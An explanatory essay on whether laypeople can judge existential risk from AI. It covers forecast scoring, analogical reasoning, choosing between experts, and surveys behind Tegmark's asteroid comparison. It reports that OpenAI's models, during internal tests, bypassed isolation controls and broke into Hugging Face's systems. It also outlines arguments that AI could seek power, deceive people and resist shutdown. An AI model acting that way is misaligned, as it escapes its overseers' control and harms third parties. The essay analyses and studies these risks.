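# Can the public judge existential risk from AI? Lay reasoning and the comparisons with asteroids, pandemics and climate change

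## The question, and what would count as judging well

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term this meaning in *Existential Risks* (2002). His definition would exclude a conventional world war or a decade of Nazi-style rule, because humanity could eventually recover. It might include a worldwide tyranny that never ended, even with billions of people still alive. Hilary Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity will die out sooner or later, if only through the heat death of the universe, so extinction is an existential catastrophe only if it comes early. Bostrom's later definition, in *Existential Risk*, uses the phrase "premature extinction".

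Many people who work on artificial intelligence think it poses an existential risk, and others in the field think the idea is far-fetched. Laypeople, meaning anyone without professional training in AI or forecasting, whatever their general education, now have to decide what to make of this disagreement. Can they judge the risk, and how would anyone tell whether they had judged it well?

People who think AI poses an existential risk argue that companies are building AI systems that pursue goals on their own, and competing to make them as capable as possible, before anyone has a reliable way to ensure that the systems have the goals their makers intended. In their view, a system that had other goals, and was better than people at planning, persuading and writing software, could gain power to achieve those goals and resist being switched off. People would then lose control of their future and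 might lose their lives.

The research project AI Impacts sets out a version of this argument along with objections to it. One objection is that it is unclear whether AI systems will tend to have goals that are bad for people. Another is that greater competence may not overcome every form of power. A third is that corporations are also more competent than any single person and pursue their own ends, so anyone who accepts the argument has to explain why corporations have not already taken over. AI Impacts also lists nine other arguments, some of which involve no runaway system. For example, AI might put catastrophic weapons within reach of many more people. Two people who agree that AI could end civilisation may therefore be imagining different ways it could happen.

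Until 2026, the debate over existential risk from AI was mostly among specialists. In July, during internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's models bypassed the controls that isolated them from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company had missed several earlier signs of trouble. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, another leading laboratory, with a post that accused the industry of "gambling with our lives" and drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger, who leads an Anthropic team that works on keeping AI systems to their intended aims, publicly backed Coxon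 and put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Many people outside the laboratories treated his figure as they would a risk estimate from an aircraft maker's head of safety.

The July intrusion supports one step of the argument, that capable systems can do harm that no human directed. Hubinger's 10% figure also depends on later steps, which the intrusion does not settle.

### Why nobody can score the forecast

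Most forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened. If a weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on a hundred days, anyone can count how many of them were wet. A forecaster is well calibrated if her stated confidence matches how often she is right. Forecasts of human extinction can't be checked this way because there is no series of past cases to count.

Suppose one person gives a 10% chance of human extinction by 2100 and another gives 1%. The Brier score, a common scoring rule, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If humanity survives, the first person scores 0.10² = 0.01 and the second 0.01² = 0.0001. If humanity dies out, nobody will be left to calculate the scores. The lowest forecast therefore gets the best score whenever scores can be calculated, and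 a forecast of zero beats any higher one even if it was unreasonable.

We would also learn little from survival about which of the two people judged the risk better. The first gave survival a 90% chance and the second 99%, so surviving would favour the second by only 0.99 to 0.90, or 1.1 to 1. Bostrom made a similar point about betting markets, where a bet on extinction can never pay out, even to someone who was right. If a catastrophe left survivors, they could check the forecasts, but they might wait centuries to learn whether the loss was permanent.

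The economist Ezra Karger, who has run forecasting tournaments on existential risk, said in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that researchers do not know how to elicit forecasts of unlikely events. The published numbers may therefore be too high or too low. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, add that feedback on accuracy comes slowly in this field and that good proxies for the long-run outcome are hard to find.

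### Four substitutes

We can judge a person's answers only indirectly, by asking whether they are coherent, whether they agree with the experts', whether the person has been right about nearer events, and whether relevant evidence changes them.

Coherence is the easiest to check. Someone who gives a 5% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 and a 3% chance of extinction from all causes has made a mistake, and a critic can see it without knowing anything about AI. Someone who thinks extinction is more likely by 2050 than by 2100 has made the same kind of mistake. Answers should also stay the same when only the wording or format of the question changes; when they don't, psychologists call it a framing effect. But very different estimates can be coherent, from one in a million to 90%. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) summary of a long-range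 forecasting tournament, reports that participants who gave higher risks for AI also tended to give higher risks for biological threats and the use of nuclear weapons. There is nothing incoherent about that pattern, which may reflect temperament or a considered view that institutions cope badly with danger of any kind.

Agreement with experts, the standard most people would use, works less well for existential risk from AI than it does for bridges or vaccines, because experts on AI risk have no track record. AI Impacts reports that typical members of several relevant groups, including AI researchers and forecasting specialists, often put the chance of extinction or a similar loss of power to AI between 0.4% and 5%. The top of that range is more than twelve times the bottom, so a layperson who wants to agree with the experts must first choose which ones. AI Impacts also notes that most of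 these groups have shown no skill at forecasting, and that none, to its knowledge, has shown skill at forecasting speculative events more than five years ahead. A person who repeats an expert's figure may be sensible to trust the expert, but has not shown that they can judge the argument.

As a refinement, Karger and colleagues propose measuring how well forecasters predict one another's judgements on questions that nobody can score. They call such measures intersubjective. In FRI's tournament, the people who did this best gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. This suggests that the lower estimates may be more accurate, but predicting what other forecasters will say is a different skill from predicting what AI systems will do.

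Accuracy on nearer events is a useful standard because it checks beliefs against the world. Superforecasters earned their standing this way, through accurate short-range forecasts in tournaments. But two people who both correctly predicted in 2025 that an AI system would break out of its test environment within two years may still disagree widely about extinction. One may think it ten times as likely as the other does, because they disagree about whether people could regain control from a far more capable system, which the Hugging Face episode did not test. Short-range questions check the early steps of the argument, where facts arrive soon. A good record on those steps is only weak evidence about the later ones, in which the extinction happens.

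The last standard is responsiveness. A good judge shifts her estimate in the right direction and by a sensible amount when she learns something relevant, and ignores a frightening picture that adds no information. She can meet this standard even if her first estimate was badly wrong. The standard is hard to apply because people often disagree about what is relevant and how much it should change an estimate. Someone who had thought AI systems could not break out of their test environments had good reason to revise that view after July, while someone who already expected it had little. An observer who saw only the size of the change might call the second person stubborn. A change of mind can also mislead, because a skilled speaker can shift opinions with a bad argument. FRI found that few participants changed their minds during its tournament, even among the most active and even though there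 was money for persuading others. They may have been stubborn, or they may have already heard the arguments.

Failing one of these tests is therefore more informative than passing it. If someone's answers are incoherent, at least one must be wrong, but answers can all be wrong and still be coherent.

### How an analogy works, and how it fails

Few laypeople can reason from the inner workings of an AI system, but they can reason by analogy from dangers they already know. Reasoning by analogy means inferring that what is true of a familiar case (the source) is also true of an unfamiliar one (the target) because the two share a structure.

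In *Structure-Mapping* (1983), the psychologist Dedre Gentner worked out which parts of the source people carry over in an analogy. She distinguished attributes, which belong to a single object (the sun is yellow), from relations, which link two or more objects (the planet revolves around the sun) or link other relations (the sun's attraction *causes* the planet to revolve). Someone who hears that the atom is like the solar system matches the nucleus with the sun and the electron with the planet. They drop the attributes, so they don't conclude that the nucleus is yellow, and try to keep the relations, especially those that belong to a connected system. Gentner calls this preference systematicity. It explains why people infer that the nucleus is more massive than the electron but not that it is hotter. Mass, force, distance and orbit depend on one another, whereas the sun's heat does not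 help keep a planet in orbit.

Gentner had some evidence that people focus on relations when they interpret analogies. She asked subjects to write down what they took comparisons such as "a cigarette is like a time bomb" to mean. Other people, who did not know the theory, sorted the statements into attributes and relations, and relations were more common. The subjects also thought an analogy was more apt when they had found more relations in it.

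All this describes how people *understand* an analogy. Whether the inference is true is a separate question, as Gentner noted, and a close match can mislead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the example of arguing that simple life may exist on Mars because microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes. Antarctica resembles the freezing Mars of today more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago. But cold makes life less likely, so the analogy gives more support to life on ancient Mars, even though the match is poorer. Counting similarities therefore doesn't help us judge an analogy, because some are irrelevant and others, like the cold, count against the conclusion.

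People are also poor at finding the right source for an analogy. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, describes an experiment in which participants had to argue about a situation that shared its underlying structure with a popular film they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. When the situation also resembled the film on the surface, 70% drew on the film, compared with 30% when it did not. Experts in a field are better at spotting a shared structure beneath different surfaces, but for everyone else, the first comparison that comes to mind may do so because of surface similarity.

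A household thermostat shows how one analogy can give a right answer and a wrong one. The anthropologist Willett Kempton (1986), in *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, interviewed a well-educated man named Bill, who thought of his thermostat as a gas pedal: the further you push it, the more power you get. Kempton guessed from a few small studies that between a quarter and a half of Americans held at least part of this view. Bill's analogy leads to the conclusion that a higher setting burns more fuel, which is correct. It also leads to the conclusion that a higher setting makes the furnace heat the house faster, which is wrong, because the furnace runs at one constant rate and the thermostat only switches it on and off. (Kempton adds a caveat: someone who comes in chilled may *feel* warm sooner if the air overshoots for a while.)

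In a car, both conclusions follow from the fact that the pedal's position sets the rate at which fuel flows. That relation does not hold in the furnace, and this disanalogy blocks the inference about speed. The conclusion about fuel is still true, but because a warmer house loses more heat through its walls. So when an analogy breaks down, it no longer supports its conclusion, though the conclusion may still be right for other reasons. Knowing more about the mechanism doesn't guarantee a correct conclusion. The husband of one of Kempton's interviewees understood that the thermostat was a switch, but he wrongly insisted that turning it down would save no fuel because he had overlooked the heat that escapes through the walls.

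The philosopher Paul Bartha has turned this kind of check into two conditions, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. First, the features that the two cases share must be clearly connected, within the source, to the conclusion being carried over. Second, there must be reason to think that the same connection could hold in the target, with no critical difference that would prevent it. An argument that meets both conditions may still establish only that an idea deserves investigation, which is a much weaker claim than that it has a probability of 10%. A comparison between AI and a more familiar danger should therefore be judged by which shared relation supports its conclusion and whether that relation holds in the target.

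## Which parts of the judgement need technical knowledge

Before laypeople compare AI with a more familiar danger, it helps to know which parts of the claim about AI they can check for themselves. The whole judgement involves five questions:

- Will AI systems surpass people?
- Can the makers of these systems control what they aim at?
- Would a failure of control be catastrophic?
- Which experts should one believe when they disagree?
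- How much risk is acceptable?

People who build AI systems have a large advantage in judging whether those systems' aims can be controlled. They have a smaller advantage in judging whether a failure would be catastrophic, and none in judging how much risk is acceptable, because that is a value judgement.

### The argument, premise by premise

The argument about losing control to AI systems, which AI Impacts calls "competent non-aligned agents", has three premises:

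1. People will build agents, AI systems that pursue goals on their own.
2. People won't work out how to make those goals compatible with human welfare and values.
3. The systems will be competent enough to gain the power to achieve their goals.

The conclusion is that AI systems will mostly control the future, to people's cost.

Laypeople can assess much of the premise about agents. Companies advertise their products as agents, and anyone can watch one write a program and run it. It is harder to tell whether a system that completes a task has a goal in the argument's sense, meaning one it would pursue in many different situations and protect from interference.

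People can judge partly by observation whether AI systems will surpass them. A translator can compare this year's system with last year's, and probably knows more about translation than the engineers who built either. Predicting whether the improvement will continue requires knowledge of computing power, data and research methods. Headline forecasts can also mislead. More than 1,300 people on the forecasting site Metaculus together gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure but thought it meant little, because the question defined parity by performance in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Looking up that definition takes no technical knowledge, though few people do it.

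The premise about goals is the most technical. Developers start with a system whose settings are random and adjust them repeatedly until it behaves as they want, rather than writing its goals in directly. They can see how it behaves in tests, but they don't fully understand what produces that behaviour. A layperson can follow this and see the worry that a system may behave well in tests because doing so serves some goal other than the intended one. AI Impacts also gives the counterargument that people have long used and improved biological products without understanding them. Bakers, for example, used yeast for thousands of years before anyone knew what it was. How reassuring this is depends on whether researchers can find out what goals a system has, and whether methods that work on today's systems will work on more capable ones. Laypeople can't judge that. Specialists can judge today's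 methods, but the premise is a prediction about research that nobody has done yet.

One reader of the AI Impacts list objected that today's systems have learned from human writing and already understand human motivations well. A layperson can see that a system could understand people's aims without sharing them, as a con artist does. Whether training can make a system share those aims is again a question for specialists.

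AI researchers have much less of an advantage in judging whether greater competence brings power. A related argument on the list is that humans dominate other animals because of our superior abilities, so AI, as a second species with abilities superior to ours, would dominate us. The counterarguments come from zoology and history. Elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but have not obviously dominated them. Powerful countries have controlled weaker ones without wiping them out, and most colonies eventually became independent. A historian can weigh these points at least as well as an engineer can. Judging some of the ways AI might cause a catastrophe does require expertise, but in other fields. Biologists know best how hard it would be to make a dangerous pathogen, and grid operators how hard it would be to take over a power grid.

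Laypeople can also check what the conclusion covers. A future under the control of AI systems might be bad for people without killing them all, so the argument supports a claim about existential risk but does not by itself show that humans would go extinct.

Estimating each premise separately shows where two people disagree. Suppose both give a 90% chance that people will build agents. One gives a 50% chance that developers will then fail to control the agents' goals and, if they fail, a 50% chance that the agents will gain decisive power. The other gives 10% for each. The first person's estimate is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 22.5%, and the second's is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.9%. The estimates differ by a factor of 25, although both people give the same chance that agents will be built. Neither estimate includes other routes to catastrophe, such as people using AI to make weapons.

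### Is the argument simple enough for anyone?

Some people who want the public to take the risk seriously think all this makes the judgement sound harder than it is. The essay *KISS AI Safety* (for "Keep It Simple, Stupid") makes the case in four sentences. Big companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars to build machines smarter than people. Nobody understands how these machines work. The evidence so far is that they lie, cheat and manipulate. If that stays true, people will either lose control of their future or all die. The writer reports that this argument has worked with people without a technical background, and says the reason is that the fear of creating something more powerful than ourselves is as old as humanity and everyone has seen *The Terminator*.

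The writer is right that nobody needs the jargon. Newspaper readers can at least roughly check the first three sentences, and anyone who follows all four has understood the main worry.

But the last sentence contains both disputed premises. The first, introduced by "if that stays true", is that researchers will not learn to control the systems' goals, which is most of what the experts disagree about. The second is that machines which lie and cheat could also overpower everyone. The short version gives no reason to believe either premise.

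The writer thinks that climate change is harder to explain and doubts that readers could describe the greenhouse effect in four sentences. One reader then did. Carbon dioxide lets sunlight through but blocks much of the infrared radiation by which the Earth loses heat, so the Earth warms until it again loses as much energy as it receives. Anyone who follows this explanation can see why the temperature rises. The four sentences about AI don't explain how lying machines would come to control or kill everyone, so listeners may fill the gap with what they remember from films.

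### Can anyone justify a number?

Someone could understand every premise and still have no good way to turn them into a probability. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that experts can't do it either, at least not well enough to justify government policy. They describe three ways a forecaster might convince a sceptic.

One way to estimate a risk is to use the record of similar cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and the estimate might vary by 20% depending on which drivers the insurer picks. To estimate the risk of extinction from AI, forecasters have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main uncertainties.

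Another way to estimate a risk is to use a trusted theory of how the event would happen. Physics provides one for asteroid impacts, but nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and politics. Some forecasters assume that human-level AI would need about as much computing power as a human brain has. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this assumption tenuous, and it has no bearing on whether people would lose control of the AI.

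That leaves personal judgement, backed by a good record on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no realistic record could show that a forecaster is good at judging very small probabilities. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability. Another does the same but never goes below 1%, so she gives 1% even to an event with a one-in-a-million chance. If true probabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the two forecasters differ on only one event in a hundred. On those events, the expected difference between their Brier scores is the square of the gap between their forecasts, at most 0.01² = 0.0001. Averaged over all events, the better forecaster leads by less than a millionth of a point per forecast, which luck easily hides. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts to tell the two apart, or about a hundred million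 under a scoring rule that penalises confident mistakes more heavily.

They conclude that forecasters' hunches about extinction are no more credible than anyone else's. A specialist may still know far more than a layperson about whether a particular safety method works, but be unable to say what that implies for the probability of extinction.

The best reply accepts most of this but rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's view that governments should not restrict AI development. They expect restrictions to increase existential risk. One of their readers replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, let alone harmful. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that would do some good even if the risk is negligible, and the reader suggested that the policies should also do good if the risk is high.

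The legal scholar Cass Sunstein usually criticises people for dwelling on the worst case, but in *Probability Neglect* (2002) he allows that it may be sensible when nobody can assign probabilities. People would then be following the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The rule is less help in deciding whether to restrict AI if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restrictions could also end in catastrophe.

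A more modest reply is that a decision rarely depends on an exact figure. Suppose a government would accept a risk of one in ten thousand. Two advisers who put the risk at 1% and 20% would give the same advice, even though neither could defend their number. Narayanan and Kapoor would say that neither adviser can show the true risk is above the limit, and they put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to restrict people's freedom. But a company that builds a dangerous system also imposes a risk on other people, and people can argue about which side should bear the burden of proof without technical knowledge.

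Another of their readers pointed out that any figure depends on how hard people try to prevent the catastrophe. Someone who gives 2% because they expect great effort might give 20% if they expected little. For AI, even "no effort" is hard to define, because companies have to make their systems controllable to some degree to sell them. Laypeople can at least ask what assumptions are behind a figure.

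### Choosing between experts

Most people will rely on experts for the technical questions, but the experts disagree. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for their work on neural networks, the technology behind today's AI. Hinton has estimated a 10% to 20% chance that AI will cause human extinction, according to Axios. Bengio has also warned of catastrophe, while LeCun has dismissed such fears.

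In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asks how novices can have good reason to trust one expert over another without becoming experts themselves. He distinguishes esoteric statements, which novices can't check, from exoteric ones, which they can. A statement can move from one group to the other. Few people can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day will know. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence novices might use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, assessments of the experts' competence (including their credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

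Credentials don't help here, since all three men won the same prize.

Laypeople can learn a little from the experts' arguments. They usually can't check the technical claims, but they may notice that one expert keeps answering objections while the other leaves them unanswered. Goldman thinks this is some evidence of greater expertise, though he warns that a quick, polished speaker may only be a practised debater. LeCun has argued that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate. People on Hinton's side reply that a system could seek power without that desire, because power is useful for almost any goal. A layperson can see that this answers LeCun's point. But LeCun also says that engineers will design systems to obey. The debate then returns to whether they can, and most laypeople can no longer tell who is winning.

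On numbers, it is two against one, and surveys show that AI researchers more widely are divided too. Goldman used probability theory to show when a second opinion adds nothing. Suppose a novice thinks that a claim is as likely to be true as false, and that an expert is three times as likely to endorse it if it is true. Once the expert endorses it, the odds are 3 to 1, or 75%. If a second expert, equally reliable, comes to the same view independently, the odds rise to 9 to 1, or 90%. If the second expert simply copies the first, they stay at 3 to 1. In general, the novice should multiply the odds by this ratio:

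P(second endorses, given that the first does and the claim is true) ÷ P(second endorses, given that the first does and the claim is false)

Even a second expert who follows the first only 80% of the time adds no evidence if that percentage is the same whether the claim is true or false, because the likelihood ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.8 = 1. Bengio can find mistakes in Hinton's reasoning, which Goldman would count as partial independence. But they have worked on the same methods for decades, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two experts who had worked separately.

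Goldman illustrates how much interests can matter by citing research on studies of new cancer drugs. Of the studies that nonprofit organisations paid for, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those that drug companies paid for. LeCun spent years as Meta's chief AI scientist, whereas Hinton left Google in 2023 and said he wanted to speak freely about the dangers. That counts somewhat in Hinton's favour. Biases that a whole field shares are harder for outsiders to spot. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that AI researchers share one. Many of them entered the field because they believed AI could change the world, so they may find it easier to believe that AI could end it.

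Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. Anyone whose phone recognises speech can confirm that all three men were right about neural networks when many of their colleagues doubted them. Their predictions about what AI would do have been less reliable. Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would soon do better, but hospitals still need them. LeCun said in 2022 that a system trained only on text would never learn that pushing a table moves the things on it, but chatbots were soon answering such questions correctly. Neither mistake has much to do with whether people could keep control of a more capable system.

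These points give laypeople a reason to take the danger seriously, but not to adopt Hinton's figure. In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, the philosopher Moti Mizrahi cites evidence that experts' judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novices', and that experts are prone to nearly all the same biases. If he is right, laypeople have even less reason to defer to experts, but that doesn't make them any better at judging the risk alone.

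### Would a crowd do better?

A group of laypeople could perhaps judge a question that none of them could judge alone. In the eighteenth century, the French mathematician Condorcet showed when this works for votes on yes-or-no questions that have a correct answer. According to his jury theorem, if each voter has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and one voter's mistakes don't make another's more likely, a majority of the group is more likely to be right than any single voter.

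If three voters are each independently right with probability 0.6, the chance that all three are right is 0.6³ = 0.216, and the chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right about 65% of the time. With 101 such voters, the figure is about 98%. But if each of the 101 voters is right with probability 0.4, the majority is right only about 2% of the time.

Nobody knows which of these crowds the public resembles on a question such as whether engineers will be able to control systems more capable than people. People might do better than chance because they have a sound general sense of how companies behave. They might do worse because they have seen the same films or all expect the future to be like the past.

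The theorem also assumes that voters judge independently, which shared news sources undermine. Suppose the 101 voters get their opinions from three news outlets, with about a third of them following each. Each outlet is right with probability 0.6, independently of the others. The majority of voters then agrees with the majority of outlets, so it is right about 65% of the time, the same as with three independent voters. If everyone follows a single outlet, the figure drops to 60%. When one resignation post spreads as widely as Jacob Coxon's did, many of the people who form an opinion that week are reacting to the same source.

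The theorem also does not apply to how much risk is acceptable, because voters are saying what they are willing to bear, and there may be no correct answer for the majority to find.

### How much risk is acceptable?

In *Perception of risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic described research showing that laypeople's ratings of a risk depend heavily on how much they dread it, whether they can control it and whether they have consented to it, while experts pay more attention to how many people are likely to die. Slovic thought that laypeople may be wrong about the number of deaths, but that they care about things that matter and that experts' calculations leave out. Suppose mountaineering and a factory's fumes each kill a hundred people a year. Someone can know this and still want the government to deal with the factory first, because they think it is worse to impose a risk on people than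 to let them choose one.

Extinction from AI would rate badly on all three counts, because most people dread it, few have control over what the laboratories do, and the laboratories have not asked for the public's consent.

Sunstein (2001), in *The Laws of Fear*, examined Slovic's work and concluded that sensible policy follows statistical evidence rather than ordinary people, who make many mistakes about risk. He later named one of these mistakes "probability neglect", in which people who feel strongly about an outcome focus on how bad it would be and think too little about how likely it is. Sunstein and Zeckhauser's *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* reports two experiments that show it. In one, people would pay the same amount to remove a vividly described risk of cancer from arsenic in drinking water, even when the risk was ten times greater. In the other, people wanted the same payment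 to accept a painful but harmless electric shock whether its chance was 1% or 100%.

Slovic and Sunstein can both be right. People can reasonably insist that a risk imposed without consent be a hundred times smaller than one they choose for themselves, but it is unreasonable to react the same way to a 10% chance of extinction as to a 0.01% chance. Sunstein accepts that ordinary people sometimes rationally care about values that experts disregard. His advice to follow the statistics is hard to apply to extinction from AI, because there are no statistics on it.

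Officials struggle with these numbers too. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that her estimate was about a thousand times higher than any they would call techno-optimistic.

Axios used an aircraft to explain why a figure like Hubinger's 10% alarms people. In its example, Boeing's head of safety tells you before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing still doesn't know how to make it safe. Almost nobody would accept that risk from a plane. The comparison works because in both cases a company knows its product might kill people, can't yet prevent it, and carries on. If anything, the comparison understates the problem of consent, since people can refuse to fly but can't opt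 out of a risk to everyone.

The aircraft analogy is imperfect, partly because people expect an aircraft maker's risk estimate to rest on tests and crash records, whereas a 10% estimate from inside an AI laboratory can be, as Axios puts it, "shorthand for enormous uncertainty". This makes the figure less reliable, but perhaps not much more reassuring. Most passengers would still leave a plane if Boeing's head of safety said that she had no data and that her best guess at the chance of a crash was one in ten.

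Grounding an aircraft also removes its danger, but if one AI company stopped, its competitors might continue. The comparison is therefore better at showing that the risk is unacceptable than at showing what any single company should do about it.

The benefits of flying and of advanced AI may differ as well. A passenger who refuses to fly loses a trip and can usually travel some other way. People who want to build advanced AI hope that it will cure diseases and lengthen lives, and patients accept operations with a one-in-ten chance of death when their illness is likely to kill them. Suppose a woman expects to live another 40 years, and AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone now. If she cared only about her life expectancy, AI would have to add about four and a half years to her life if she survived to make the risk worthwhile, because 0.9 × 44.4 is about 40. She might object even if it added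 twenty, because the same gamble puts her children at risk, or because nobody asked for her consent. An AI researcher could tell her whether the 10% and the twenty years were plausible, but not whether she should accept the gamble.

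## The comparison with an asteroid

In a 2023 *Time* article, *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark asked readers to imagine that astronomers had discovered a large asteroid heading for Earth, and that half of them gave it at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction. He expected that humanity would rush to deflect it. Yet he wrote that half of AI researchers give AI at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction, and that the most influential responses have been denial, mockery and resignation.

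His argument has three premises:

1. If half of all astronomers gave an asteroid at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction, humanity should make a major effort to deflect it.
2. Half of all AI researchers give AI at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction.
3. The two cases do not differ in any way that matters.

The conclusion is that humanity should make a major effort to steer AI in a safer direction.

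Tegmark leaves the premise about differences unstated, and he writes about what people would do, whereas the version above is about what they should do. The argument is stronger with "should" because of the film he invokes, *Don't Look Up* (2021), in which astronomers have a workable plan to deflect a comet but lose out to celebrity gossip, lobbyists and people who deny that the comet exists. People who behaved like that would not act on the astronomers' warning, even though they should.

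The film is a satire about climate change, as Tegmark acknowledges, so its comet has some features that real comets lack, such as supporters who want to keep it because it is valuable. Someone who thinks the film describes AI well may have noticed a resemblance between AI and climate change.

### Did half of AI researchers give a 10% chance?

Tegmark took his figure from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), which ran in the summer of 2022. The organisers contacted about 4,271 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 738 (17%) answered at least some questions. Respondents had to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median probability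 for the worst outcome was 5%, though 48% of respondents gave it at least 10% and 25% gave it zero.

About half of the respondents did give a figure of 10% or more, but for a different outcome from the one in Tegmark's summary. "Extremely bad" can include outcomes that people survive, such as a lasting tyranny. The 10% also applies only if the machines are built. A researcher who gave 10% but thought there was an even chance that anyone would build them would put the overall risk from such machines at 5%.

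AI Impacts asked some respondents more directly about the chance that AI will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was again 5%. Other respondents were asked for the chance that the same outcome would happen because people could not control AI systems, and their median was 10%. The second probability can't be higher than the first, since losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause the outcome. Different people, chosen at random, answered each question, so no individual contradicted themselves. AI Impacts suggests that the gap may be noise, or that respondents found the more specific story easier to believe.

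Some of Tegmark's readers objected that he had not mentioned the 17% response rate. Others pointed out that only 149 people, under 4% of those AI Impacts contacted, answered the direct question about extinction. But the 48% came from a different question, about "extremely bad" outcomes, and few people answered the direct question mainly because AI Impacts asked it of only some respondents.

A low response rate matters more if worried researchers were more likely to reply. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, addresses this in AI Impacts' *FAQ* with evidence from the 2023 round, which had a response rate of 15%. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. About 95% of people who answered one question reached the end, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. Respondents who had given little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human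 machines had the same median estimate, 5%, as everyone else. Campaigners are therefore unlikely to have produced the result, though nobody knows how the other 85% would have answered.

The later surveys support Tegmark's claim better than the one he cited. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024) reports on a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, in which between 41.2% and 51.4% gave a chance above 10%, depending on the wording. AI Impacts published the next round in September 2026, using answers from December 2024. The median answer to the direct question had doubled to 10%, according to a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Of the 1,489 people who answered some version of the question, 51% gave at least 10%. The response rate had fallen to 10%, and researchers at the leading AI companies were probably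 under-represented. Cybernews got a similar result from just 103 researchers in October 2026. More than four in ten gave at least a 10% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe this century, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*.

Even the direct question covers more than extinction, though people who quote the answers tend to forget this. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute said that the median researcher sees "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". A researcher who answered 10% may have been thinking mostly of outcomes in which people survive but lose power. Those outcomes would still be existential catastrophes, whereas Tegmark's asteroid would cause extinction.

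AI researchers also may not treat their 10% as astronomers would treat theirs. Portfolio mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. AI Impacts asked respondents what pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, and 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. Astronomers who gave an asteroid a 10% chance of killing everyone would make it their main concern and would not want it to arrive sooner. Some AI researchers may not fully believe the 10% they report. Others may believe it but think that the benefits are worth the risk, or that slower development would not reduce it.

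### What astronomers did about a 3% chance

Tegmark's asteroid is imaginary, but in February 2025 a real one briefly had a 3% chance of hitting Earth on 22 December 2032. A telescope in Chile had detected the asteroid, named 2024 YR4, two months earlier. The European Space Agency's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* put its width at 40 to 90 metres. An asteroid that size could severely damage a local region but is far too small to threaten humanity.

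A planetary defence response began once the chance of asteroid 2024 YR4 hitting Earth passed 1%. According to Universe Today's *As Expected, the Threat from 2024 YR4 has Essentially Dropped to Zero*, this meant a greater effort to understand the asteroid and its path. Two UN-endorsed international groups monitored it, but nobody launched a mission to deflect it. Scientific American reported that astronomers planned to observe it with the James Webb Space Telescope in March and May.

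The chance kept rising until 18 February, when it reached 3.1%. NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) described this as the highest the agency had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger. The next day, after another night of observations, it fell to 1.5%. Sky at Night Magazine gave it as 0.28% on 20 February and 0.005% on 23 February. Two days later both agencies gave the all-clear, with final figures of 0.0017% from NASA and 0.001% from ESA, according to Dunn's Associated Press report *Asteroid 2024 YR4 Is No Longer A Threat To Earth, Scientists Say* (2025).

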